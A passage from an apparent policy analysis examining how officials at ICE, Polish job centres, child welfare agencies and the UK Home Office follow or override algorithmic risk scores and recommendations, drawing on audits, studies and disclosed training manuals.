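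Defenders can reasonably say that officials should have to explain an override. Without such a rule, outcomes might again depend on who gets the file, as they do with US asylum judges. But if officials must give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing becomes the easier choice. An agency can avoid this by requiring reasons either way, as the US tax agency does when its classifiers select or accept a return.

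### Whether a weak check is better than none

Defenders also reply to all three claims that an official who catches a few mistakes is better than nobody. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that Michigan's unemployment agency once used a fraud system with no human involvement, and that an audit found 93 percent of its accusations were wrong. We can't know how many of these an overworked official would have stopped, but a human check might have stopped some.

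Even just reading the output can catch errors. In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, one participant described a social worker who had an AI tool summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely wrong. If she had not read it, the person might not have received the right care plan. Participants also complained that public servants rely too heavily on such tools.

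An official may also be useful for reasons other than correcting errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including protecting the dignity of the people affected, providing accountability and slowing the process down. A claimant may value talking to someone who listens even if the outcome stays the same.

Green's second criticism is the main answer to this reply. Suppose a city has 1,000 decisions to make and, with no official involved, would accept only a tool that gets at most 20 of them wrong. Because an official will sign, it accepts a tool that gets 100 wrong. If the official catches a quarter of these mistakes and makes no new ones, 75 people still receive a wrong decision, compared with at most 20 under the better tool and no official. But if the city would have used the worse tool anyway, the official has spared 25 people a wrong decision.

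### What the two sides disagree about

Defenders and critics can agree on much of this reasoning and still disagree about a particular agency, because they make different assumptions about four questions of fact:

1. **How closely do officials follow the score?** The two sides differ over whether officials still agree when the score is wrong, and whether seeing it changes what they would otherwise have decided.
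2. **What conditions do they work under?** Defenders assume conditions in which officials can disagree. Critics expect heavy caseloads, unexplained scores and extra work for anyone who overrides.
3. **Does the sorting settle the case beforehand?** An official may decide freely but only after the agency has stopped a claimant's payments. Officials also may never see the faulty claims that the score let through.
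4. **Does review catch errors?** To answer this, an agency has to count the wrong outcomes that officials correct, the ones they miss and the correct outcomes that they change for the worse.

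## How closely officials follow the score

A careful official and one who rejects recommendations at random can have the same override rate but leave very different numbers of people with a wrong decision. The rate alone therefore doesn't show how well officials review recommendations, though defenders of scoring cite overrides as evidence that officials really decide, and critics cite how rare overrides are.

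Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Two officials each review all 1,000 and reject 50, so both have an override rate of 5 percent. One picks which to reject at random and will probably catch two or three errors, while the other reads the files and catches 40.

If each case has only two possible outcomes, an official who rejects a correct recommendation creates a new mistake:

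| Who signs | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Official who rejects at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 95 |
| Official who reads the files | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The official who rejects at random nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, and the careful one cuts it by more than half.

An override rate is more useful if we also know in which direction officials departed from the system and what they did when the agency changed it. There are three main reasons why officials might accept a recommendation:

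- **Agreement:** they looked at the case and reached the same conclusion.
- **Deference:** they trust the computer and do not check enough.
- **Hierarchy:** their managers want that outcome and can correct anyone who departs from it.

When an agency changes its software but keeps receiving the same kinds of cases, the change can help show why officials follow the recommendations. Officials who followed the old recommendations because they agreed with them would keep making the same decisions, and so would override the new recommendations more often. Officials who deferred to the software would change their decisions with it, whether it became stricter or more lenient. If managers determined the decisions, these would move in the direction managers wanted, and supervisors would overrule staff who resisted. US immigration authorities have changed their detention software many times, and researchers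 have obtained the records.

### The US immigration detention tool

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a computer tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to recommend whether to hold the people it arrests while their immigration cases continue. ICE uses a different score for migrants it supervises outside detention. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed how the Risk Classification Assessment worked from more than 1,700 pages of internal documents, which they obtained only after suing. By early 2013 ICE was using the tool across the country to guide decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

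An officer makes sure that ICE's databases contain the person's criminal record, immigration history and current charges. The officer then interviews the person and records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or pregnancy. The software checks whether the law requires detention. It also adds up points for the risk that the person will endanger the public and, separately, for the risk that they will abscond, which ICE calls flight risk.

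In the first version, a conviction for a minor offence in the past five years added 2 points to the public safety score. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence added 7, as many as a homicide. For flight risk, a final removal order that the person was not appealing added 5 points, and having a spouse or child with US citizenship took off 2. The software then combined the two scores:

| Flight risk | Public safety risk low (0 to 4) | Public safety risk medium (5 to 11) | Public safety risk high (12 or more) |
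|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| High (2 or more) | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

Bond is money that a person pays to leave detention. The tool suggested $1,000 for each point in the two scores combined, so someone with 7 points for a drink-driving charge and 3 for flight risk would get a suggested bond of $10,000. The tool could also recommend detention without bond. At first it did so mainly for people whom the law required ICE to detain and people who had returned after being removed.

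The officer who ran the assessment could agree or disagree with the recommendation and add comments. A supervisor then made the final decision. The supervisor's screen showed the person's age, citizenship, risk levels and recommended outcome, but the supervisor did not have to open the individual factors behind them. A supervisor who disagreed had to write an explanation. Home Office staff in the UK must also explain why they reject their tool's recommendations.

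Some people could ask an immigration judge to reconsider their detention, but hearings were not automatic. ICE did not show the judge the tool's result. For many people, the supervisor therefore effectively decided whether they were detained.

Supervisors could not override "supervisor decides" because it was not a recommendation. Koulish and Evans (2021) found in *Punishing with Impunity* that about 22 percent of cases between 2012 and 2016 fell into this group. The override rate therefore depends on whether these cases are counted. If supervisors override 78 recommendations in 1,000 cases, the rate is 7.8 percent of all cases, but 10 percent of the 780 cases with a recommendation.

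### How ICE changed the tool to reduce overrides

In February 2013, soon after the national launch, supervisors overrode 25 percent of the tool's recommendations. The most common reason was that the person was in expedited removal, a procedure in which an immigration officer can order someone's removal without a hearing before a judge. The tool recommended detention with the possibility of bond for these people, and supervisors changed it to detention without bond.

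The next most common reason was drink-driving. In roughly 30 percent of cases involving a charge or conviction for it, supervisors refused a bond that the tool had recommended. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a record, and headquarters had told staff that the tool did not replace local policy. Supervisors in those offices who overrode the tool may have been applying the local rule automatically, without considering the individual.

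ICE dealt with both problems largely by changing the tool. By August 2013 the tool was automatically recommending detention without bond in expedited removal cases. In January 2014 headquarters announced wider changes to bring the recommendations closer to the decisions staff were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the tool.

Under the first version of the tool, a person with two traffic offences in the past five years and strong family ties would get 4 points for the offences. That counted as a low risk to public safety, and the tool would recommend release. In 2014 ICE lowered the top of the low range from 4 to 3, so the same person became a medium risk and the tool left the decision to the supervisor. A supervisor who detained this person in 2013 had to explain why they were overriding the tool, but after the 2014 change the same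 decision was no longer an override.

ICE also made the tool more lenient in some ways, halving the points for petty theft and giving more weight to family ties. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and the later changes, but received no documents showing any. The records they did receive linked the stricter treatment of criminal history to supervisors' existing habits, and contained no finding that people the tool had rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes. Koulish and Evans report that ICE also judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, a measure on which a tool that copied its users' mistakes would have scored perfectly.

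In February 2015 ICE changed the scoring again to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points for flight risk, enough to put a person in the high category whatever family he or she had in the US. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Koulish and Evans counted the final decisions in 454,891 cases:

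| Period | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to January 2014 | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 92% | 3% | 6% |

We can't tell from the table how much the tool influenced supervisors. Bonds almost disappeared once it stopped recommending them, but at about the same time the administration changed whom ICE was supposed to arrest and detain. Supervisors may have been following the tool, or they may have been responding to the new policy or to a different mix of people.

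### Overrides that changed while the tool stayed the same

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million of the tool's assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. They measured what they call dissent, which mainly means overrides by supervisors but also includes officers' objections. They looked at periods when ICE did not change the algorithm, so that a change in the scoring could not explain any change in dissent.

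How often staff dissented from the score changed a great deal, even within a single version of the tool. Under one version, dissent fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 presidential election. Staff may have been getting used to the tool. Under another version, in use from May 2015, dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. This rise is harder to explain, because staff had already had the tool for years.

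Staff dissented most often when the tool rated someone a low risk to public safety. Under the earlier version, they dissented in about 33 percent of low-risk cases and 18 percent of high-risk ones. Under the later version, the rates were 20 percent and under 2 percent. The drop in high-risk cases is not surprising, because by then the tool recommended detention without bond for everyone in that category, which many supervisors had wanted from the start.

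Koulish and Calvo attribute part of the gap between low-risk and high-risk cases to a punitive bias among staff. Their statistical method separates the part of the gap that measurable differences, such as caseload and flight risk, can explain from the part they cannot. These differences explained 10.2 of the 14.9 percentage points in the earlier version, but only 8.7 of 18.6 in the later one. The unexplained part may well include a preference for detention, but it would also include any relevant facts about the cases that the data did not record.

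One episode suggests that political events unrelated to how dangerous a person was could directly affect decisions. The union that represents ICE officers had opposed the tool, and on 26 September 2016 it endorsed Donald Trump for president. Staff dissented in 26 percent of low-risk cases over the surrounding six weeks, but in 43.5 percent the day after the announcement and 53.1 percent the following day. In a statistical model of the same weeks, the effect was much smaller, with the endorsement adding about 4.6 percentage points to the gap in dissent between low-risk and high-risk cases.

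For years, supervisors in these records openly rejected computer recommendations they thought too lenient, and headquarters often gave way. This suggests that officials did not automatically trust the computer's output.

### What happened when ICE removed the option of release

On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. It referred cases two-thirds less often than before and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

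Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden change to estimate the tool's effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions just before and just after a given date. People ICE arrested in the first days of June were probably much like those it arrested a week later. So if release decisions dropped abruptly on 5 June, and nothing else changed that day, the new software is the likely cause.

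Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers became only slightly more likely to reject a recommendation to detain. If they had been judging each person independently, they would have overridden the tool much more often and released about as many people as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

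Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of those to detain. Hausman contrasts this with US criminal courts, where judges in one study overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release defendants and more than half of those to detain them.

Officers may have treated recommendations to detain and to release differently because they expected more trouble for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone harmless. If they had trusted computers too much, they should have accepted both kinds of recommendation. The extra paperwork doesn't explain the difference, because supervisors had to justify overrides in both directions. Hausman also suggests that the tool's recommendations may have carried more weight with ICE officers because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

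The law also explains part of the pattern. In a random sample of ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, Koulish and Evans found that more than 54 percent of detainees were in expedited removal or a similar procedure. Officials had little or no freedom to release many of them, so when they followed a recommendation to detain, they were often just following the law. But the law did not change on 5 June, so it cannot explain why releases fell then.

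ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk on the same day it removed the release option, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. The data did not include nationality or ethnicity, so he also could not test whether the changes affected some groups more than others. Officers may also have taken the new software as an instruction from management, in which case it would still have reduced releases, but because officers were obeying managers rather than trusting the computer.

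Koulish and Evans observe that dissent from the software's recommendations fell sharply after June 2017. This would have happened to some extent even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, if the old software recommends releasing 100 people, and staff release 40 and detain 60, the override rate is 60 percent. If the new software recommends detaining all 100, and staff release only 20, the override rate drops to 20 percent, because detaining someone now counts as following the software. Someone who saw only the override rates might conclude that the software had become much more accurate.

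### Releases against the tool's recommendation

A June 2024 audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, gives more recent figures. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3 percent. Almost all of those released had a high flight-risk score, and 328 had a high public safety score. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises the audit.

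Three percent is a low rate, but it means officials departed from the tool thousands of times. The auditors checked a sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71 percent. This finding shows how well officials explained the releases, not whether the releases were sensible. Some may have had little to do with risk, since ICE had money for an average of 25,000 detention beds a day and processed more than 273,000 people in 2023.

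The auditors looked for releases that ICE should have prevented or explained better. HSToday's summary doesn't mention a similar check for people ICE detained unnecessarily. An officer who reads such an audit may well conclude that releasing someone needs more justification than detaining them.

ICE was still using the tool at the time, but unevenly. Officers had skipped the assessment for 33 percent of the people in detention in 2023, down from 43 percent the year before. Offices in New York and Newark completed all their assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in Houston, which completed 31 percent, said each office could do things its own way. The unit that had overseen the tool closed in January 2017, and ICE had not assigned anyone else to oversee it.

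ICE agreed to put an office in charge and to write a formal policy on when officers must run the assessment and how they should justify departures from it. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation on the formal policy. More consistent use of the assessment would make the override rate easier to interpret, because the rate now leaves out everyone ICE detained without one.

### Fewer than 1 change in 100 at Polish job centres

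Override rates can be even lower when a system determines what help people get. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which set the support they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

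The earlier formula for agreement makes it unlikely that the clerks independently reached the same conclusions as the computer. With two possible answers and independent mistakes, a tool and an official can agree 99 percent of the time only if each is right at least 99 percent of the time, or if both are almost always wrong. Few people would claim that level of accuracy for a short interview about somebody's job prospects. The arithmetic is slightly different with three profiles, but near-perfect agreement still needs an explanation.

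Clerks may have trusted the result, lacked the time to question it or worried about what their managers would think. They may also have made the same mistakes as the computer, because both worked from the same answers. Or they may have influenced the profile earlier, since a clerk who asks the questions and enters the answers can sometimes tell which answer will lead to which result. If a clerk chooses an answer with the profile in mind, the clerk has used discretion, but the records will show that the clerk accepted the result.

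### Experiments on trust in algorithms

Experiments can separate some of these explanations because researchers control what people see. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe three experiments they ran in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence means following a computer's output when it fits one's existing beliefs and discounting it when it does not.

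In the first experiment, 605 participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. Other information in the file gave them reason to doubt the prediction. Participants who received it from the algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who received it from the expert.

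The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied whether the advice matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched the stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. An official who does the same might override a tool quite often and still make decisions more discriminatory, by rejecting its recommendations mainly when they contradict a prejudice.

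The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They did not trust the algorithm more than the expert either, but there was no evidence of selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The experiment doesn't show whether the scandal had made the civil servants unusually careful about ethnicity or whether the earlier finding doesn't apply to people who make such decisions for a living.

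These results are evidence against the idea that people trust advice more because it comes from a computer. But participants could have relied too much on both the algorithm and the human expert, so the results do not show that people check a computer's advice properly. Participants also had no queue of cases and no supervisor who could overrule them, so the results cannot show how much those pressures contribute to deference in a real office.

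According to ICE's records, staff followed the risk tool when it recommended detention and often rejected it when it recommended release. This could be selective adherence, but local policies and supervisors also favoured detention, so we cannot tell how much of the pattern came from the staff's own beliefs.

### Two studies from child welfare

Two studies published in 2026 followed officials who used real risk scores, but both were done in child protection, not benefits, tax or migration. Child protection teams discuss reports of abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. They have more time to talk than many benefits officials do, and a child can die if they miss a dangerous case. The findings are useful for comparison, but they don't show how a benefits office behaves.

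Haim and Vaithianathan used a technical problem in a large county in the western United States to study the effect of risk scores. The case system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they compared the change in morning decisions after the county introduced the score with the change in afternoon decisions. For example, if the share of low-risk reports that teams chose to investigate fell by 5 percentage points in the mornings and 1 point in the afternoons, the estimated effect of having the score available would be a 4-point reduction.

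The score's actual effects were modest. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive assessment. It had no clear effect on how they handled higher-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, so officials might rely on a score less over time than a pilot of a few months would suggest.

A team could have good reason to ignore this score. The score used a family's history but not the facts in the new report, so the team could know about an injury that the score did not reflect. It also predicted something slightly different from what the law required the team to decide.

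*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings and transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county had introduced a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and it randomly assigned some teams to see the score.

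Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to find reasons to dismiss it, for example by saying that the model relied too much on a family's past or did not account for the context. The researchers found only two instances in which caseworkers changed a decision because of a high score.

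The caseworkers did not object to the tool in principle. They treated the score as one more piece of information, often after they had formed an opinion. This is close to what defenders of scoring say officials do, but it means the score could rarely correct a caseworker who was wrong. Even at a score of 20, the model predicted removal for only 35 percent of children, so caseworkers could reasonably disagree with a high score. Researchers filmed the caseworkers soon after the launch and with their knowledge, so the caseworkers may have discussed the score more carefully than usual.

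### Deference, agreement or hierarchy

The best explanation for the fall in overrides at ICE between 2013 and 2016 is that staff agreed with the tool more often, largely because ICE had changed it to match their judgments more closely. Ordinary pressure from superiors explains this period poorly, because the political leadership had introduced the tool partly to limit detention, and supervisors in the field resisted.

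By June 2017 the leadership and much of the staff wanted the same thing, but hierarchy explains what followed better than agreement or deference to computers. Agreement cannot explain why releases halved when the software changed. Deference to computers is a poor explanation because staff had often rejected the software's earlier recommendations to release people. Supervisors also overruled officers who still released people, which points to hierarchy. Some officers may have deferred to the software as well, since a recommendation to release could have given them the confidence or the cover to let someone go. For the 3 percent of releases in the inspector general's audit, the explanations on file are too poor to show what officials were thinking.

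The Polish figure is so low that clerks probably did not reach the same conclusions as the score independently, but it does not show whether they deferred to the score, were pressured to accept it, or steered the interview. In child welfare, caseworkers mostly trusted their own judgement and agreed with the score when it matched that judgement.

The contrast between ICE and child welfare suggests that officials follow a system most closely when it recommends an action that their managers also want. The two services differ in too many other ways for this to be certain, but it would explain why a risk score barely affected decisions in child welfare while a change to ICE's software halved the number of releases.

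## What officials see, how long they have and what they may change

Officials' freedom to depart from a recommendation depends on their time, information and authority. An agency can limit any of these without telling staff to follow the recommendation, for example by leaving a fact off the screen or by asking for an explanation only from those who disagree.

Agencies seldom publish the screens their officials see or the instructions they follow. We know more about two immigration tools at the UK Home Office because campaigners and lawyers obtained redacted training manuals through freedom of information requests. The manuals are the main evidence in Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint the campaign group sent to the UK data protection regulator in August 2025. They describe how staff are supposed to work, so they don't show how carefully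 staff read files in practice.

### Accept, reject or hold

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, searches Home Office records for people who might be suitable for a particular enforcement step, such as removal from the country. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool runs on hand-written rules rather than a trained model. The department has several sets of rules for different teams.

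The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) sets out how the team that prepares removals uses the tool. A user with "manager" access first chooses an action, then filters the list of people the tool has found and allocates them to a group of caseworkers. "Manager" describes the user's software permissions and not necessarily their seniority. The filters include age, nationality, location and the dates when people must report to the Home Office. Caseworkers click "Get Next" to receive the highest-priority recommendation, so they choose neither the person nor the action.

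The case opens with the proposed action and a row of tabs. Privacy International lists them as personal details, documentation, reporting status, barriers, harm, family status and vulnerability. A barrier prevents removal, as an undecided asylum claim does. The first tab shows the person's name, date of birth, nationality, gender and reference numbers, but the redactions hide most of the other tabs' contents.

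Caseworkers on this team may not rely on the tabs alone. They must also check Atlas, the main casework system, and any other relevant Home Office system before making a decision. They then have three choices:

| Choice | What the caseworker has to do | How long the decision can be changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Confirm that any updates are in the casework system | 5 days |
| Reject | Tick at least one reason, explain it and update other systems where necessary | 20 days |
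| Place on hold | Select a reason and explain it | No limit |

The Home Office lets staff put a case on hold only for a short time and tells them not to use holds to manage their work. One reason they can give for a hold is that they want to refer the case to a manager. A caseworker who is unsure can therefore ask for help but has to explain the delay, since every option except acceptance requires an explanation.

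In the Home Office's removals team, the caseworker who accepts a recommendation also confirms that the updates are in the main casework system. Staff who accept a recommendation that someone should report to the Home Office digitally must also set this up themselves. So although the Home Office says that someone must still enter an accepted action in the main system, this does not mean there is a further check.

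### Instructions for different teams

Staff who use other rules see much the same screen but do not all get the same instructions. Privacy International compared the training materials for six sets of rules:

| Purpose of the rules | What the materials tell staff to check before a first decision | Time to change an acceptance or a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing removals | The tool's record and other Home Office systems | 5 or 20 days |
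| Action against people refused status under the EU Settlement Scheme | No explicit instruction | Until the next weekly batch of cases |
| Moving people to digital reporting | That the personal details are correct and the recommendation is appropriate | 5 or 20 days |
| Action when people report to the Home Office | No explicit instruction | 5 or 20 days |
| Tracing people who have absconded | The tool's record and other Home Office systems | 5 or 20 days |
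| Sharing cases with other public bodies | The tool's record and other databases, using separate guidance notes | Unclear |

The amount of instruction officials receive does not match what is at stake. Staff who decide whether someone should report digitally get at least basic instructions on what to check. The Home Office told the immigration inspectorate that people can be detained on the spot when they report to the department, but the materials for the rules that apply to them do not explain how to review a recommendation.

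Staff deciding whether to detain someone have to judge how soon they can remove the person, what risk the person poses to the public and whether he or she is vulnerable. Privacy International argues that none of the materials explain which information matters most or how to weigh it. The materials are software manuals, so this guidance might belong instead in the Home Office's separate policies on detention and vulnerable people. But Privacy International also found that none of the relevant enforcement policies mention the tool. Caseworkers can therefore read both the manuals and the policies without learning how much weight to give the tool's recommendation.

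The person concerned can't supply the missing information either. Joan Pryce could send in a tenancy agreement, but according to Privacy International, the Home Office doesn't tell people that IPIC has picked them out, and they can't comment on its recommendation. If IPIC's record and Atlas contain the same mistake, a caseworker who checks both will probably miss it.

### Why rejecting takes more work than accepting

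The Home Office says it asks staff to explain why they reject a recommendation because the explanations help it find faults in the rules or the data. It also wants staff to update its other systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. A developer trying to fix a rule learns more from an explanation such as "this person has an appeal pending" than from many acceptances without comment.

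The department learns only about the mistakes that caseworkers notice. If a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation, there is no explanation for a manager to compare with the file later. Privacy International regards this difference between accepting and rejecting a recommendation as a "design nudge", a feature that makes agreement easier. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group's summary of its complaint, argues that such features discourage proper scrutiny.

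How strongly this nudges caseworkers to accept depends on their workload. If a caseworker has 40 recommendations to review in a day and rejecting one takes three extra minutes, rejecting two adds only six minutes. Rejecting 15 adds 45 minutes, and a caseworker with a backlog might start accepting doubtful recommendations. The disclosed manuals do not set a time for each case, so we don't know which example is closer to an ordinary day. The absence of targets reduces the pressure to accept, but rejecting a recommendation still takes longer.

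Privacy International sees the time limits as a second nudge, because staff have four times as long to change a rejection as to change an acceptance. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since an accepted case moves on towards enforcement and a change made in the tool after a few days might come too late to matter. But migrants would benefit more from having the longer period after an acceptance, because a wrong acceptance can lead to detention, while a wrong rejection usually delays enforcement. The difference probably has less effect than the demand for reasons, because a caseworker who has finished a case and has a queue waiting will rarely go back to it, whichever time limit applies.

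The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot offers a little evidence of how staff responded. It found an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign of the risk of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the tool picked more suitable cases. Staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting a case, and the evaluation recommended changing the list. So at that stage the explanations gave the developers little of the information they were supposed to provide.

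Solicitors at the firm Duncan Lewis searched their clients' Home Office files for mentions of the tool. According to Privacy International, the entries the solicitors found concerned clear-cut cases, such as people who could not be removed because they had no travel document. The group takes this as evidence of superficial review. This evidence is weak because caseworkers do not have to explain why they accept the tool's output, so the files would look the same whether or not they had reviewed it carefully.

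Managers can download a report that shows who accepted, rejected or held each case, when they did so, and why any were rejected. They could use it to find a caseworker who accepts everything, or one who rejects more than colleagues do. Under the rules for sharing cases with other public bodies, such as the health service or the benefits department, managers check a sample of accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either decision. They also have to tell the team that runs the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". This instruction makes sense as quality control, because many rejections may well mean that a rule is faulty, but a caseworker might still take it as a hint to reject fewer cases.

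IPIC caseworkers therefore have the authority to say no and access to much of the information they need, but they lack guidance on how to use that information and receive no input from the person concerned. The largest unknown is whether they have enough time.

### The harm score and the ankle tag

The second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, left the reviewer with less to decide. The Home Office must electronically monitor people on immigration bail who face deportation, unless monitoring would be impractical or would breach their human rights. Most of them have criminal convictions. They wear a GPS ankle tag that tracks their location all day, and may later move to a handheld device that also tracks them and requires several fingerprint scans a day. The Home Office reviews each case every three months, and from November 2022 it used the tool in these reviews.

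Reviewers began by collecting the facts by hand. *Gathering Information for EM Review Tool*, a Home Office guide published in 2025, advised them to put everything in a notepad or Word document first. To find out when a device was last in contact, they had to search a shared inbox for the latest email with a particular spreadsheet, then look up the person's name with the middle name deleted. Finding data could therefore take up much of a reviewer's time, and copying it by hand could introduce errors.

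The reviewer then entered the person's reference number in a form, and the tool filled in the name, gender and sentence. It also calculated a harm score. Home Office policy sorts offences into four harm categories, with illegal entry rated low, theft medium and false imprisonment very high. The scores run from below 150 to 600 and fall into five tiers, but the department has not disclosed the formula that turns an offence into a score.

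The score determined how long the person had to wear the ankle tag before switching to the handheld device. A score of at least 400 put someone in the second-highest tier, which typically corresponds to a six-year prison sentence. The minimum for that tier was 12 months on the ankle tag and 30 months on the handheld device. The policy describes these periods as indicative, but the training materials told reviewers to check that the minimum had passed before they approved a switch.

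The reviewer then answered questions about vulnerability. If the reviewer recorded a properly evidenced health problem or other vulnerability that justified a change of device, and a sufficiently senior official had authorised the change, the tool went straight to its recommendation. Otherwise the reviewer entered any missed appointments, new convictions, attempts to tamper with the strap and failures to charge the battery. The tool compared missed appointments and charging failures with a secret limit for each tier. It treated people in any tier as non-compliant if their device had been out of contact for more than seven days without a good explanation. The reviewer also had to state whether the person's removal from the country was imminent and whether any other risk was high enough to keep the tag on.

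The tool then produced either a red result, which meant the person should stay on the ankle tag, or a green one, which meant they should switch to the handheld device. It could not recommend ending monitoring.

### What the reviewer could alter

Reviewers could reject the recommendation and edit incomplete or inaccurate entries in the form. Their answers also influenced the result. Two reviewers could read the same medical letter and disagree about whether it justified a change of device. This discretion would not show up as an override, as with the answers that Polish job-centre clerks entered.

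Privacy International found no point at which a reviewer could correct the harm score itself. A reviewer might think, for example, that the score exaggerates the danger posed by a man in the second-highest tier who has charged his tag and kept every appointment for nine months. Under the training materials, the reviewer still could not move him to the handheld device for another three months. More time or a better explanation of the score would not help, because the reviewer lacks the authority to move him sooner.

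A reviewer who wanted to end the monitoring altogether had to reject the tool's recommendation and work without a standard form. According to the training materials, reviewers should consider whether the person still needed monitoring, but the tool could not recommend ending it and the standard forms covered only the two devices. The form for switching devices included a prewritten statement in the reviewer's name that began "I have decided it is proportionate".

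A second official checked the reviews, but appears to have checked lenient decisions more closely, as in the audit of ICE's releases. An authorising officer had to approve any switch to the handheld device and could send the case back. For decisions to keep someone on the ankle tag, the materials mention only a report with the outcome and feedback.

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews and says it used the tool in all of them. It ended monitoring in 0.9 percent, or about 16 cases. Privacy International considers this evidence of defective oversight. The figure is consistent with that, but the law requires monitoring for this group in most circumstances, so even careful reviewers might rarely have ended it.

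The same figures amount to nearly 30 reviews per working day. The number of reviewers is not public. Ten people would have had about three reviews each per day, which leaves time to read a file, while three people would have had about ten each, on top of the searches through inboxes and spreadsheets. Before the tool came into use, the immigration inspectorate had raised concerns about resources in the unit that ran the tagging. *An inspection of the global positioning system GPS electronic monitoring*, which covers March and April 2022, urged the unit to work out what it could achieve with the staff it had and called for comprehensive training for new and existing staff.

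### The Home Office's reasons and the state of the complaint

The Home Office described the review tool as an interim solution until IPIC could do the same job. It said both tools apply its published bail guidance to its own data and give the caseworker a recommendation to consider. On this account, the harm score makes reviewers treat similar offences alike, and the form saves them from writing out the same details each time. But a reviewer who can't correct the score can't help someone whose offence was less serious than its category suggests.

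The department keeps the details of IPIC secret, arguing that people who knew how it sets priorities could avoid enforcement. It says it tests the rules each year on a random sample of data. The ICO's 2024 ruling allowed this secrecy but did not settle whether caseworkers' reviews were good enough under data protection law.

The Home Office says it stopped using the review tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made the work more efficient. Privacy International doubts that it stopped then, citing a May 2024 letter in which the department told a tag wearer's solicitors that staff had entered their client's details into a "support tool" during a review. The date of that review is redacted, so it may have taken place before August 2023. The department's January 2025 bail policy still mentioned that decision-makers might have access to such a tool, which could mean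 that the tool was in use or that nobody had updated the text.

Privacy International's complaint asks the ICO to make the Home Office either stop using both tools or bring them into line with the law. The group argues, among other things, that the harm score is in effect a solely automated decision. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. In February 2024, after an earlier complaint from the same group, the ICO had found that a separate Home Office pilot to tag asylum seekers was unlawful. Privacy International had still not heard of a decision on the two tools when it wrote its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging*, after a new border law passed in December 2025.

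### A high score without a reason in the Netherlands

The risk model was only one part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although the scandal is often blamed on an algorithm. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and works out the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a trained model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with high scores by hand.

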